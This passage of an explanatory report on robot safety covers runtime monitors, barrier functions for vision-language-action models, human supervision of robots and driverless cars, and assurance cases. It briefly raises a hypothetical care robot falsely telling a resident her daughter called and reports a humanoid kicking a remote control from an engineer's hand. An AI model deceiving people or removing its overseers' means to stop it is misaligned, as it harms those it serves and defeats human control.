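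Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) used this design in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots, and tested it on a simulated drone that patrolled a city for 104 hours. The backup took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times, while the complex controller remained in control more than 96% of the time. The drone still crashed 34 times. Each time, the monitor had switched to the backup, but the computer did not run it soon enough.

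Shielding blocks individual actions instead of replacing the controller. Suppose the care robot moves over floor tiles near the top of the stairs. It can move 0, 1 or 2 tiles per step, and its speed can change by only 1 at a time. If it is one tile from the edge and has just moved 2, it must move at least 1 more, so it will fall. A program that works backwards from the fall marks this state as doomed, then finds the actions that lead to it. The shield would therefore stop the robot from speeding up from 1 to 2 tiles per step when it is three tiles from the edge, although that move alone would not take it over.

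*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) tested a variant of the shield on the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player. No move is completely safe, so the shield blocked those that were much riskier than the best one available. On a small board with one ghost, a learning program won 84% of its games with the shield and 4% without it. On a large board with four ghosts, it won 35% with the shield and none without it. The shield had an accurate model of how the ghosts move, and a similarly accurate model of how a visiting toddler moves would be hard to obtain.

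A control barrier function is suited to continuous movement. It assigns a number h(x) to each state x, which is zero or above if the state is safe and negative if it isn't. For example, h could be the gap between the arm and the nearest obstacle. The monitor allows only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is zero when h is zero and grows as h grows. If α(h) is 10h, with distances in metres and time in seconds, an arm 10 centimetres from the obstacle may approach at up to 1 metre a second. At 1 centimetre it may approach at only 10 centimetres a second, and at zero it may not approach at all. An arm that starts in a safe state and always obeys the condition will never make h negative. When the controller requests a forbidden movement, the monitor substitutes the permitted movement closest to it.

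### Barriers around vision-language-action models

These monitors don't require anyone to understand the controller, so researchers have begun adding them to vision-language-action models, the large networks that turn images and instructions into movements. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a barrier called AEGIS. A separate AI model first identifies the obstacle most likely to be in the way. Software then locates it with depth cameras and encloses it in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. A second ellipsoid encloses the robot's hand, and the barrier keeps the two ellipsoids apart.

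In 1,600 simulated trials, the robot avoided collisions 68.9% of the time with AEGIS and 17.1% without it. Hu and colleagues prove that the hand can't hit the obstacle if the software identifies the right object and the ellipsoids completely enclose the object and the hand. They attribute the remaining collisions to cases where these conditions weren't met and to other parts of the arm, which AEGIS does not guard.

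Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, reran AEGIS on the same benchmark and found a similar collision rate, 30.75%. Agarwal also built a barrier that guards the wrist and forearm as well as the hand, and tracks moving obstacles. In simulations that mostly used moving obstacles, the arm disturbed the obstacle in 27% of trials with this barrier and 66% without it. On a real tabletop arm, it touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 trials with the barrier and 11 of 16 without.

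Better cameras would probably not prevent all these collisions. In one set of simulations, the arm disturbed the obstacle in 22% of trials when the barrier relied on cameras, and in 18% when the barrier received the obstacle's exact shape and movement. The barrier did not protect the elbow and upper arm, and it used only an approximation of how the rest of the arm would move. Agarwal therefore presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

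Other researchers have tried building the barrier into the process that generates the movement, instead of correcting the movement afterwards. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) reports that this avoided collisions in 82.81% of trials on Hu and colleagues' benchmark. That is a large improvement, but a robot that hits something in about one in six trials is still not safe around a frail person. The benchmark is deliberately difficult, with obstacles placed near the target or in the robot's path, so the collision rate in an ordinary kitchen could be much lower.

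### What each guarantee assumes

All these safeguards offer conditional guarantees:

| Safeguard | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit | Contact stays below the chosen threshold | The force sensor works, and engineers have allowed for the load, its edges and the part of the body |
| Separation distance | The robot stands still before anyone reaches it | The sensor detects the person, who moves no faster than expected, and the brakes work |
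| Simplex | The robot stays where the backup can rescue it | The proof describes the real robot, and the switch happens in time |
| Shielding | The robot never enters a forbidden state | The model includes everything that could happen, and a safe action is always available |
| Barrier function | h never falls below zero | Positions and shapes are accurate, the robot moves as commanded, and a permitted command exists |

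Each assumption can fail. In 6 of 624 simulated trials, the AI model in Agarwal's system identified the wrong object, and the barrier protected that one instead. If this happened in the flat, the robot might avoid a coat on a chair while its arm swung towards the resident.

The robot's movements may also differ from the model. If a wet kitchen floor halves the care robot's braking to 1.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1.05 metres to stop, and the resident can walk 1.92 metres in that time. The required distance therefore grows from 1.8 metres to almost 3. For the same reason, a shield that relied on the robot slowing down by one tile per step would let it get too close to the stairs.

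The brakes may be slow or broken. If they engage 0.3 seconds late, the robot and the resident come another 0.93 metres closer before the robot begins to slow down. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that safety standards require engineers to use worst-case computing times and to consider hardware faults, so they couldn't rely on an average reaction time of 0.2 seconds. If the brakes don't engage at all, no separation distance is large enough, so the robot needs a second way to stop.

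Finally, there may be no safe command. If someone pushes a chair against the arm from one side while the resident approaches from the other, every movement may bring the arm too close to something. When no command satisfies all the conditions, Agarwal's system carries out the original, unfiltered command. A real product would need a tested fallback, which is usually to stop.

### When stopping is dangerous

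Cutting the power makes most factory arms safe, since their brakes hold them in place. But a robot that stops while pressing someone's hand against a table may keep pressing. DGUV's guide therefore requires a way for trapped people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes.

Stopping can be dangerous when a care robot is lifting a resident out of bed. If its arms go limp, it will drop her, and if they lock, she may hang half out of bed until somebody comes. The safest response might be to lower her slowly, but this requires working motors, sensors and software, and one of them may have just failed.

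Driverless cars can't always stop safely either. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo taxis stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked streets. Moving out of the way can be worse. In October 2023 a human driver in the same city knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. The taxi then tried to pull over, as Cruise taxis normally did after a crash, and dragged her about six metres.

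When a two-legged robot loses power and falls, it can hit someone hard. If a humanoid weighs 35 kilograms and its centre of mass is 70 centimetres above the floor, a fall can release up to 240 joules of energy, compared with about 2 joules for the 10-kilogram arm in the earlier calculation moving at its permitted speed. A robot that met the force limits while standing could therefore injure someone badly if an emergency stop made it fall.

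*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls this problem the "fail-passive gap". A humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride, so engineers can only use the longest time they have measured. The robot may also walk towards the person it is supposed to avoid. The researchers limited its speed and route but do not claim certified safety for the whole robot.

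A humanoid could crouch or sit down before switching off, but the program controlling this would have to keep the robot balanced during a fault, perhaps on a slippery floor or after a push. That program would be much harder to verify than a brake, so the humanoid would lose much of the advantage of a simple backup.

### The unfinished standard for humanoids

Existing standards leave gaps for robots of this kind. According to the proposal for a new standard, which BSI published, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, does not cover industrial workplaces. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is due in about May 2028. The project was approved in May 2025, according to ZDNet Korea.

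By June 2026 the standard had reached the committee-draft stage, at which national members comment on the text. ISO limits it to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it won't cover humanoids in homes or at shows. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A second part will cover installing the robots for particular jobs.

Manufacturers may have to sell humanoids before the standard is ready. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. According to a guide described in Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), five planned ISO texts on humanoids and legged robots had yet to be published. China has proposed at least 100 standards for humanoids by 2028, covering ethical requirements, testing and safety (Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026)).

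### How much usefulness safety costs

Monitors based on cautious assumptions can keep a robot from doing its job. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, say that standard distance monitors cause unnecessary stops because they are designed on the assumption that people walk at a constant speed. Their control barrier function also uses a person's acceleration to predict how close she will come to the robot. It can slow the robot and limit how far the robot strays from its path, but it depends on accurate measurements of her acceleration.

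Safeguards can make robots more useful or less. With AEGIS, the average task completion rate rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, because robots that knocked things over often blocked their own way. But on the longest tasks, the rate fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues explain that avoiding an obstacle can take the robot into positions that were rare in its training, where the controller may behave erratically. In Agarwal's trials with stationary obstacles, the robot avoided the obstacle but failed to finish its task about 22% of the time, up from 1.5%.

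When a safeguard stops a robot from finishing a task, the result may be harmless if the robot was putting a bowl in a cupboard, but if it was bringing a resident her heart tablet, the failure could hurt her more than a light bump would. Manufacturers therefore need to count the tasks a safeguard leaves unfinished as well as the collisions it prevents.

### Harms without a distance or a force

These methods work when engineers can define danger using quantities that the robot measures, and the robot can avoid it by moving differently. They are much less useful against deception. If the care robot falsely tells the resident that her daughter has called, its speed, force and position may all be safe. An ethical governor could block the message, but only if it could reliably detect that the message was false.

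Automatic safeguards have difficulty preventing neglect because stopping the robot often causes the harm. A monitor can raise an alarm if the robot hasn't brought someone their tablets by nine o'clock, but blocking dangerous actions won't deliver them. Detecting that the person has gone two days without a proper conversation is harder, and deciding whether they wanted one is harder still.

A robot can move gently and keep its distance but still treat people unfairly. Suppose a manufacturer's robots misunderstand residents with a certain accent and take twice as long to bring them what they ask for. Nobody can discover this without comparing many homes. Research on humanoids has also concentrated on physical safety. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that fewer dealt with social and ethical questions than with physical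 safety.

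## What can human supervision prevent?

A nurse watching the care robot could notice things that automatic safeguards miss, such as the robot falsely telling the resident that her daughter has called. People understand privacy, fear and embarrassment without needing formal definitions, so manufacturers often respond to worries about robots by promising that a person will be in charge. How much harm this supervision prevents depends on what the person does, how much time they have and how many robots they oversee.

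### Four ways to put a person in charge

Under direct remote operation, a person steers the robot from a distance, often through its cameras. The operator can tell a sleeping grandson from a coat and can ask the resident what she wants. But operators see only part of the scene, react after a delay and make mistakes. At the science museum in Xiangyang, for example, the employee with the remote control misjudged the distance to the girl.

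A robot can instead prepare an action and wait for a person to approve it. The care robot's manufacturer might require this before the robot sends a picture or lifts the resident. Someone would then have had a chance to stop the robot from sending the picture from the bathroom. Approval suits actions that can wait and are hard to undo. It does nothing about actions for which nobody thought to require approval, and waiting is dangerous if the resident is choking.

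Someone can also watch the robot work and stop it when something looks wrong. A watcher can catch dangers that nobody foresaw, especially ones that build up slowly, such as the robot following a frightened resident from room to room. But a sudden blow happens too fast for a watcher to prevent, and neither a stop button nor an automatic stop helps against neglect.

Help on request needs the fewest people, because the robot works alone and calls someone only when its software detects a problem. This works well for a blocked corridor or an unreadable label, but it fails when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong result. For example, the robot won't call anyone if its software mistakes a glass table for free floor.

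### A second and a half

Suppose the care robot's arm is moving at 1 metre a second, and its supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to notice a problem, decide what to do and press a button. Before the arm even starts to brake, it travels

1 m/s × 1.5 s = 1.5 metres.

In most kitchens the arm would have hit the resident by then. If the supervisor is in another country, the picture might take a quarter of a second to arrive and the command another quarter to return, so the arm would travel 2 metres before the command reached it. To keep that distance to 10 centimetres, the arm could move at only 5 centimetres a second. An automatic monitor that reacts in 0.2 seconds would allow ten times that speed.

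A kick leaves supervisors even less time to intervene. On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in Xinjiang while performing a martial-arts show. NDTV quotes the newspaper Shanghai Daily as saying that he was not seriously hurt and that his mother thought the staff were slow to react. The Daily Caller News Foundation attributes the quotation to a post on X. The boy's parents went to the police (TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show, and HK's LegCo discussion* (2026)). Chinese state media reported that the park paused the show, according to East Idaho News' *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* (2026).

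Nobody has confirmed whether a person was controlling the robot. The AI Incident Database lists remote-operation systems among the technologies allegedly involved, and identifies the robot only as "likely" a Unitree G1. Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, writes that the robot was performing a programmed routine.

On either account, it was probably too late for anyone to intervene once the leg was moving. An attendant could have stopped the show earlier, when children came within reach. A barrier would have kept them out of reach without depending on anyone's attention.

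Supervisors can also lose the means to intervene. In September 2026, a humanoid robot developed at the Chinese Academy of Sciences kicked the remote control out of an engineer's hand during a test, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026).

### The operator in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had an operator in the driver's seat whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the trip in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The operator's phone streamed a video throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again six seconds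 before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. Supervision could have saved her, but Uber had left little else to protect her if the operator failed to respond. The car's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for a second in case it was a false alarm, and did not warn the operator until that second was over. Uber had also switched off the car's original emergency braking because the radars might have interfered with each other.

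Five months earlier, Uber had started using one operator per car instead of two. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and the original emergency braking. It also installed a system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds.

The NTSB concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that the more reliable the automation is, the more likely they are to miss one. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. An operator who has watched a car behave well for weeks may start to feel that it is safe to look away.

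People supervising an automated car may fail to prevent a crash even when they are watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised a very reliable driving system on a test track. After about half an hour the car failed to avoid an obstacle, and 21 of them (28%) crashed into it. Reminders had kept the drivers who crashed looking at the road with their hands on the wheel, and they were looking at the obstacle. Many had expected the car to avoid it.

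### Following a robot that has already failed

A supervisor who is paying attention must also be willing to overrule the robot. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a robot that had already performed badly. The robot first guided each participant through a building, and it guided half of them poorly. A few minutes later, the researchers set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke, and all 26 participants followed the robot.

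In *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor that his team had expected only some people to trust the robot. Because the study had only 26 participants, up to about 11% of people in general might still refuse to follow it. In smaller follow-up trials, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

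These participants had little time and may have assumed that a guide robot knew a better way out, so a trained supervisor in a quiet office might be more sceptical. But *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from a related experiment without smoke or alarms. People decided whether images showed enemies or civilians, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, they usually changed their answers, which made them considerably less accurate. Someone who approves a robot's proposals all day might defer to it in the same way.

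### One supervisor and twenty robots

Companies save money when one person supervises many robots. Suppose a supervisor looks after 20 care robots, each of which needs help 2% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that two or more need help at once is

1 − 0.98²⁰ − 20 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹ ≈ 6%.

That is about half an hour in an eight-hour shift. With 40 robots it rises to 19%. The assumed figures are realistic for early driverless taxis. In 2023 Cruise said that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

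The calculation holds only if the robots need help independently of one another. In that case, the chance that all 20 need help at once is about 10⁻³⁴. But if a bad update causes all of them to need help at once, and the supervisor spends three minutes on each call, the last resident waits 57 minutes.

Human supervision can slow down when many robots need it at once. During the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo taxis blocked streets. Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

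### Remote help for driverless cars

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people remotely assist their driverless vehicles. None would disclose how often this happens, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that figure, outsiders can't calculate how busy the remote workers are.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half of them work in the Philippines. China long required about one remote operator for every three cars, according to Human Progress, but has since relaxed the rule.

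One person for 43 cars is less alarming than it sounds, because Waymo sends each request to whoever is free. Suppose all 3,000 cars were on the road and each needed help 2% of the time (an invented figure). If each worker were assigned 43 cars, two or more of those cars would need help at once about 21% of the time. If the workers shared all the cars, requests would outnumber workers only about 9% of the time. Sharing does not help much when a power cut affects a whole city, because many cars need help at once.

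The companies' replies to Markey describe different arrangements:

- Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, lets its remote workers give information and advice but not drive. They work 12-hour shifts.
- May Mobility's workers can suggest manoeuvres, or approve ones that the vehicle proposes outside its usual behaviour.
- Tesla's workers may drive a car themselves as a last resort. The limit is normally 2 miles an hour, or 10 if the car's software permits it.
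- Waymo's workers answer questions from the cars and don't watch them continuously. Specially trained staff can prompt a stopped car to leave a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but had never done so outside training.

The speed limits make sense given human reaction times. A car travels 6.7 metres in 1.5 seconds at 10 miles an hour, and 1.3 metres at 2 miles an hour.

Connection delays add to this. Waymo's letter gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. May Mobility's delay is usually 100 to 140 milliseconds but can reach 500. Markey's office argues that such delays are a safety risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo replies that its workers don't drive. An extra tenth of a second matters little when a worker takes several seconds to answer a question, as long as the car keeps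 itself safe in the meantime.

The companies also say their vehicles will reject dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this, because the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. A car can reject advice to drive into a cyclist it has detected, but if it asks a person about something its own software can't settle, it may be unable to recognise a wrong answer.

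### When nobody asks

Help on request also works only if the robot asks before it acts. In October 2023, a Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and did not detect that she was underneath, so the car dragged her as it pulled over without waiting for a person's approval. The movement took only seconds, so a remote worker would have had little chance to understand the situation and stop the car.

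Cruise could have required the taxi to stay still after hitting anyone until a person had examined the scene. That rule would probably have prevented the woman from being dragged, but it could also leave a taxi stopped on a motorway or a railway crossing. Waymo told Markey that it designs its cars to pull over after a collision with or without confirmation from a remote worker. Without that confirmation, the safety of someone trapped under the car would depend on the software detecting them.

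### Strangers in the flat

Remote operation of a home robot raises different problems, because the operator may see the resident undressed or read her letters. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid for the home. If Neo can't do a chore by itself, the owner can book a session in which an employee controls it and sees through its cameras. 1X says the owner must approve each session, can put rooms off limits and can have software blur people in the video.

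These protections also limit what the operator can prevent. An operator who sees only a blurred figure may not notice that the resident is flushed with fever, and one who is barred from viewing the bathroom can't check whether she has fallen there. The manufacturer could make an exception for emergencies, but a person or a program would then have to decide what counts as one.

Privacy is at risk even when a company means well. In 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that workers had shared pictures from test versions of the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner in private online groups. One picture showed a woman on the toilet. The workers labeled pictures for training and didn't control the robots, but a remote operator would have similar access.

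### A backstop or someone to blame

Supporters of supervision can point to Uber's record. Its software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, yet in the 18 months before Herzberg's death Uber recorded only two incidents in which one of its cars hit something while driving itself. Its operators had probably prevented others. A robot with no supervisor would also be less safe in the many situations where a person does have time to help.

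The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a supervisor may end up protecting the company more than the public. When an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can take the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the system and its maker. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

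The Tempe case fits her description in part. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. The website Visual Expert calls this surprising, because the NTSB accepted that monitoring automation makes people less vigilant. Prosecutors said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*, 2019). The operator was later charged with negligent homicide and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

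But the operator could have acted in time, and she had a video playing on her phone, so it is reasonable to hold her partly responsible. Uber could also have predicted that some operators would look away, and it had cameras it could have used to check. Elish's argument applies more fully when a manufacturer blames a supervisor for a blow from a robot arm that had travelled 1.5 metres before anyone could react.

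Supervision works best when the robot moves slowly or waits, giving the supervisor time to understand what is happening. The supervisor needs a clear view of whatever could go wrong and a way to stop the robot that works even if the connection fails, and must be allowed to use it without being punished for false alarms. The robot also needs a safe response when nobody answers. Aurora requires its lorries to stay safe without a reply, for example by pulling off the motorway. Zoox, another driverless-taxi company, told Markey that it can make fewer taxis available when its remote staff are too busy.

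A manufacturer can also test its supervisors. Airports insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to check that security staff notice them, and the care robot's manufacturer could stage faults in the same way. If supervisors caught all of 300 staged faults, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1 in 100 faults of that kind. The staged faults would have to come without warning, at the end of a night shift as well as at the start. They would also have to be about as rare as real ones, because people who expect a fault every few minutes will watch more carefully than people who haven't seen one for months.

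## How is a robot judged safe enough to use, and who answers for the harm that remains?

A manufacturer may have a proof about part of a robot's software, a record of injury-free hours, a speed limit and a supervisor. None of these alone shows that the robot is safe enough to use, so engineers combine them in an assurance case. This is a structured, reviewable argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

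Britain's offshore oil industry formally adopted assurance cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, according to Porter, Habli and colleagues in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022). In defence, aviation and healthcare, these cases often help regulators decide whether a system may go into service. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) cites NASA researchers who consider assurance cases the most suitable method for increasingly autonomous aircraft, although Europe's aviation regulator did not explicitly mention them in its guidance on machine learning.

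### An assurance case for a delivery robot

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry linen and medicines along its ward corridors. The main claim is that the robot is acceptably safe for this job, which the hospital defines as less than one injury per 10,000 hours. Engineers break the claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. They also write down what each piece of evidence assumes, and any reason to doubt it, which they call a defeater. (All the figures here are invented.)

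| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot stops before it reaches anyone standing in its way | A proof that the software brakes when the scanner reports anything within 60 centimetres | The scanner detects everyone | Nobody has tested it with raised wheelchair footrests |
| The robot never exceeds 0.8 metres a second | Tests of a limiter in the motor | The floor is level | One corridor has a ramp |
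| The robot injures someone less than once in 10,000 hours | 33,000 injury-free hours at another hospital | The corridors there are similar | 30,000 of those hours were in basement corridors that patients don't use |
| A stuck robot gets help | A supervisor answered 300 test calls within a minute | The network works | The signal fails in the lift |

At 0.8 metres a second, the robot travels 16 centimetres in the 0.2 seconds it takes to react. It needs another 32 centimetres to stop if it brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The total is 48 centimetres, so 60 centimetres is enough.

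The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the scanner detects every patient. If it misses a raised footrest, the robot doesn't brake, even though the proof is still correct. The test record adds only limited separate support, because the robot spent just 3,000 hours among patients. By the rule of three, those hours support a claim of less than one injury per 1,000 hours, which is ten times the target rate. The supervisor would react too late to prevent a collision, and the speed limit would only make it milder.

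The hospital could test the scanner with wheelchairs, add a second scanner higher up, or collect another 27,000 injury-free hours on wards with an attendant walking beside the robot. It could also keep the robot in the basement, where the 30,000 hours already collected meet the target. Narrowing the claim in this way is often the easiest way to repair an assurance case, but nurses would have to fetch the medicines from the basement.

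Confidence in the whole argument is hard to estimate. Suppose the engineers are 95% confident in each of the four claims, and the argument needs all four to be true. Their confidence in the whole could be anywhere from 80%, if no two claims could fail together, to 95%, if the claims could only fail together. Farrell and colleagues say that combining proofs, simulations, tests and physical experiments into one convincing case is an unresolved problem. They add that engineers who use different techniques on different parts of a system can't always be sure they are verifying the same property.

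### Methods for building the argument

Researchers at the University of York have published two sets of reusable arguments for robots. The earlier one is for learned components, such as a network that detects people. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Decide which safety requirements apply to the component.
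2. Translate them into requirements that the network can be tested against.
3. Collect suitable data and check it.
4. Train the network.
5. Verify it.
6. Install it in the robot and test it there.

For example, a car may need to identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. Engineers turn part of this requirement into a rule about the boxes the network draws around people in an image. No box may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole person.

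*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency-braking component that detects pedestrians, and reports that the process produces 34 items of safety evidence. AMLAS is mainly for networks trained on labelled examples before use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to trial-and-error training, with a goods-delivery vehicle as the example, but leaves a demonstration on a physical robot for future work.

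AMLAS takes the robot's overall safety requirements as given. If the hospital's requirements don't mention raised footrests, a team could complete all six stages and still produce a detector that misses them.

The other York method covers the whole machine. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) require an argument that the robot is safe both inside and outside its operating domain. If somebody props open a door and the delivery robot rolls out into the car park, it has to recognise that it has left the area it was designed for and do something safe. But SACE assumes that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe", and it doesn't cover law, ethics or how to manage safety after deployment.

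UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, first appeared in April 2020. It requires an independent assessment and a safety case (an assurance case about safety), and it lists many topics the case must address. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a number of test miles, so two manufacturers could meet it with different levels of risk. One useful requirement is that manufacturers keep measuring whether the case's assumptions hold in use. For example, the hospital could count how often the robot's bumper touches something the scanner missed.

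In 2020 Fisher and colleagues proposed certifying an autonomous system in three layers, according to the kind of decision it makes:

- **Reactions:** low-level control, such as steering and braking.
- **Rules:** normal conduct, such as giving way to a patient on a trolley.
- **Principles:** decisions in unusual situations, such as whether to enter a forbidden corridor to get out of the way during a fire.

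Engineers can then choose a suitable method for each layer. They might use simulation and mathematical analysis for the braking, and model checking for the rules. If the principles are explicit in the software, engineers can also check why the robot chooses an action. For example, they can check whether a car is speeding because it has the wrong speed limit in its memory or because speeding is the only way to avoid an accident.

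Fisher and colleagues suggest working out the requirements by starting from how people qualify for the same job, including what examiners never test. No rule requires a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, because any pilot would notice if one came off. Regulators also have to specify how much work the system must do, because otherwise an automated air traffic controller could prevent every collision by grounding all aircraft.

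Layered certification suits robots whose software is divided into layers. It is much harder to apply to a vision-language-action model, which may have no such divisions. Even certified rules depend on what the robot detects.

### Arguing for a conclusion chosen in advance

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She thinks safety engineers should instead look for ways the system could cause harm.

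Her critics have to deal with the example of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, and Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that if it had been prepared carefully, it would have revealed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. But the people preparing it widely assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. BAE Systems, the main contractor, left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to its customer.

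*CoDefeater* (2024) cites the crash as an example of confirmation bias. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists other criticisms, including a lack of guidance on how to build a good argument and difficulty expressing uncertainty.

Supporters of assurance cases reply that the people who write them can be required to argue against their own case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends searching systematically for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and recording them in the case. It also describes a "countercase", which argues that the main claim is false. External review is another good defence against bias, but it usually happens only occasionally, and mostly near the end, when changing the design is expensive.

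*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. The claim that the delivery robot stops for everyone is rebutted if it hits a wheelchair during a trial, and undercut if the trial included no wheelchairs. It helps to look for both kinds, because someone who looks only for failures would miss that gap in the trial.

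These methods partly answer Leveson's objection because they require people to look for problems. But *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that the search for defeaters can also suffer from confirmation bias and become superficial. A team could list fifty minor doubts and miss the one that matters. Hiring an outsider is not enough either. Haddon-Cave found that the defence company QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod case, had failed to do its job properly. Reviewers need enough time and access to find problems, and the authority to stop the robot from going into service.

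### Safe enough for whom?

An assurance case needs a definition of "acceptably safe", and people disagree about what it should be. Suppose the hospital estimates how many people its deliveries will injure each year:

| People injured a year | Porters push trolleys | Robots make deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Porters | 10 | 2 |
| Patients | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 6 |

If the test is a net reduction in harm, the robots pass, because they prevent five injuries a year. But the porters get all the safety benefit, while three more patients are hurt. The hospital may also save money on wages, and some porters may lose their jobs.

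Another test is that a robot should be no worse than a competent human. The robots fail this test for patients, because they injure four times as many patients as the porters do. The comparison may be hard to make in practice, because few hospitals record every time a trolley bumps into someone. The choice of human also matters. Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. That is a tougher standard than Waymo's comparison with all drivers, including drunk ones. A robot that only matches a porter may still be a bad deal for patients if the hospital gets all the benefits.

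British safety law often requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". A court said in 1949 that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose the hospital could fit every robot with a second scanner for £40,000 in total, preventing injuries it values at £30,000. The scanners would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the hospital would probably still have to buy them. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also treats some risks as unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing them. Its suggested limit for the public is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year.

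This test protects patients from cheap designs, but it doesn't require that they get anything in return for the risk that remains. Porter and colleagues try to address this with an ethics assurance case. Its main claim is that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to use the system. Engineers list the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's autonomy for each group, then compare the lists. No group may bear only risk, and a group that bears risk and receives very little benefit must get a larger benefit or compensation.

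Porter and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary driverless-taxi service. Pedestrians might gain cleaner air, which the council would monitor, and taxi drivers might get retraining. In the hospital, patients could more reasonably accept a small risk if the robots brought their medicines sooner or the hospital spent the savings on more nurses.

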